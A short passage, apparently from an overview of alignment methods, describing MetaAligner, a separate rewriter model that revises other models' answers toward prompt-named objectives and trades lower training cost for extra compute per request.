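With all of these methods, replacing the base model means repeating the training. *MetaAligner* avoids this by training a separate model that rewrites another model's answers to improve them on the objectives named in the prompt. The same rewriter works with different base models, including ones whose parameters are not public, and the paper reports using up to 93.63% fewer GPU training hours. However, each request requires more compute, because the system generates both an original answer and a rewritten one. The smallest rewriter has 1.1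 billion parameters, so the second answer can take much less compute than the first.
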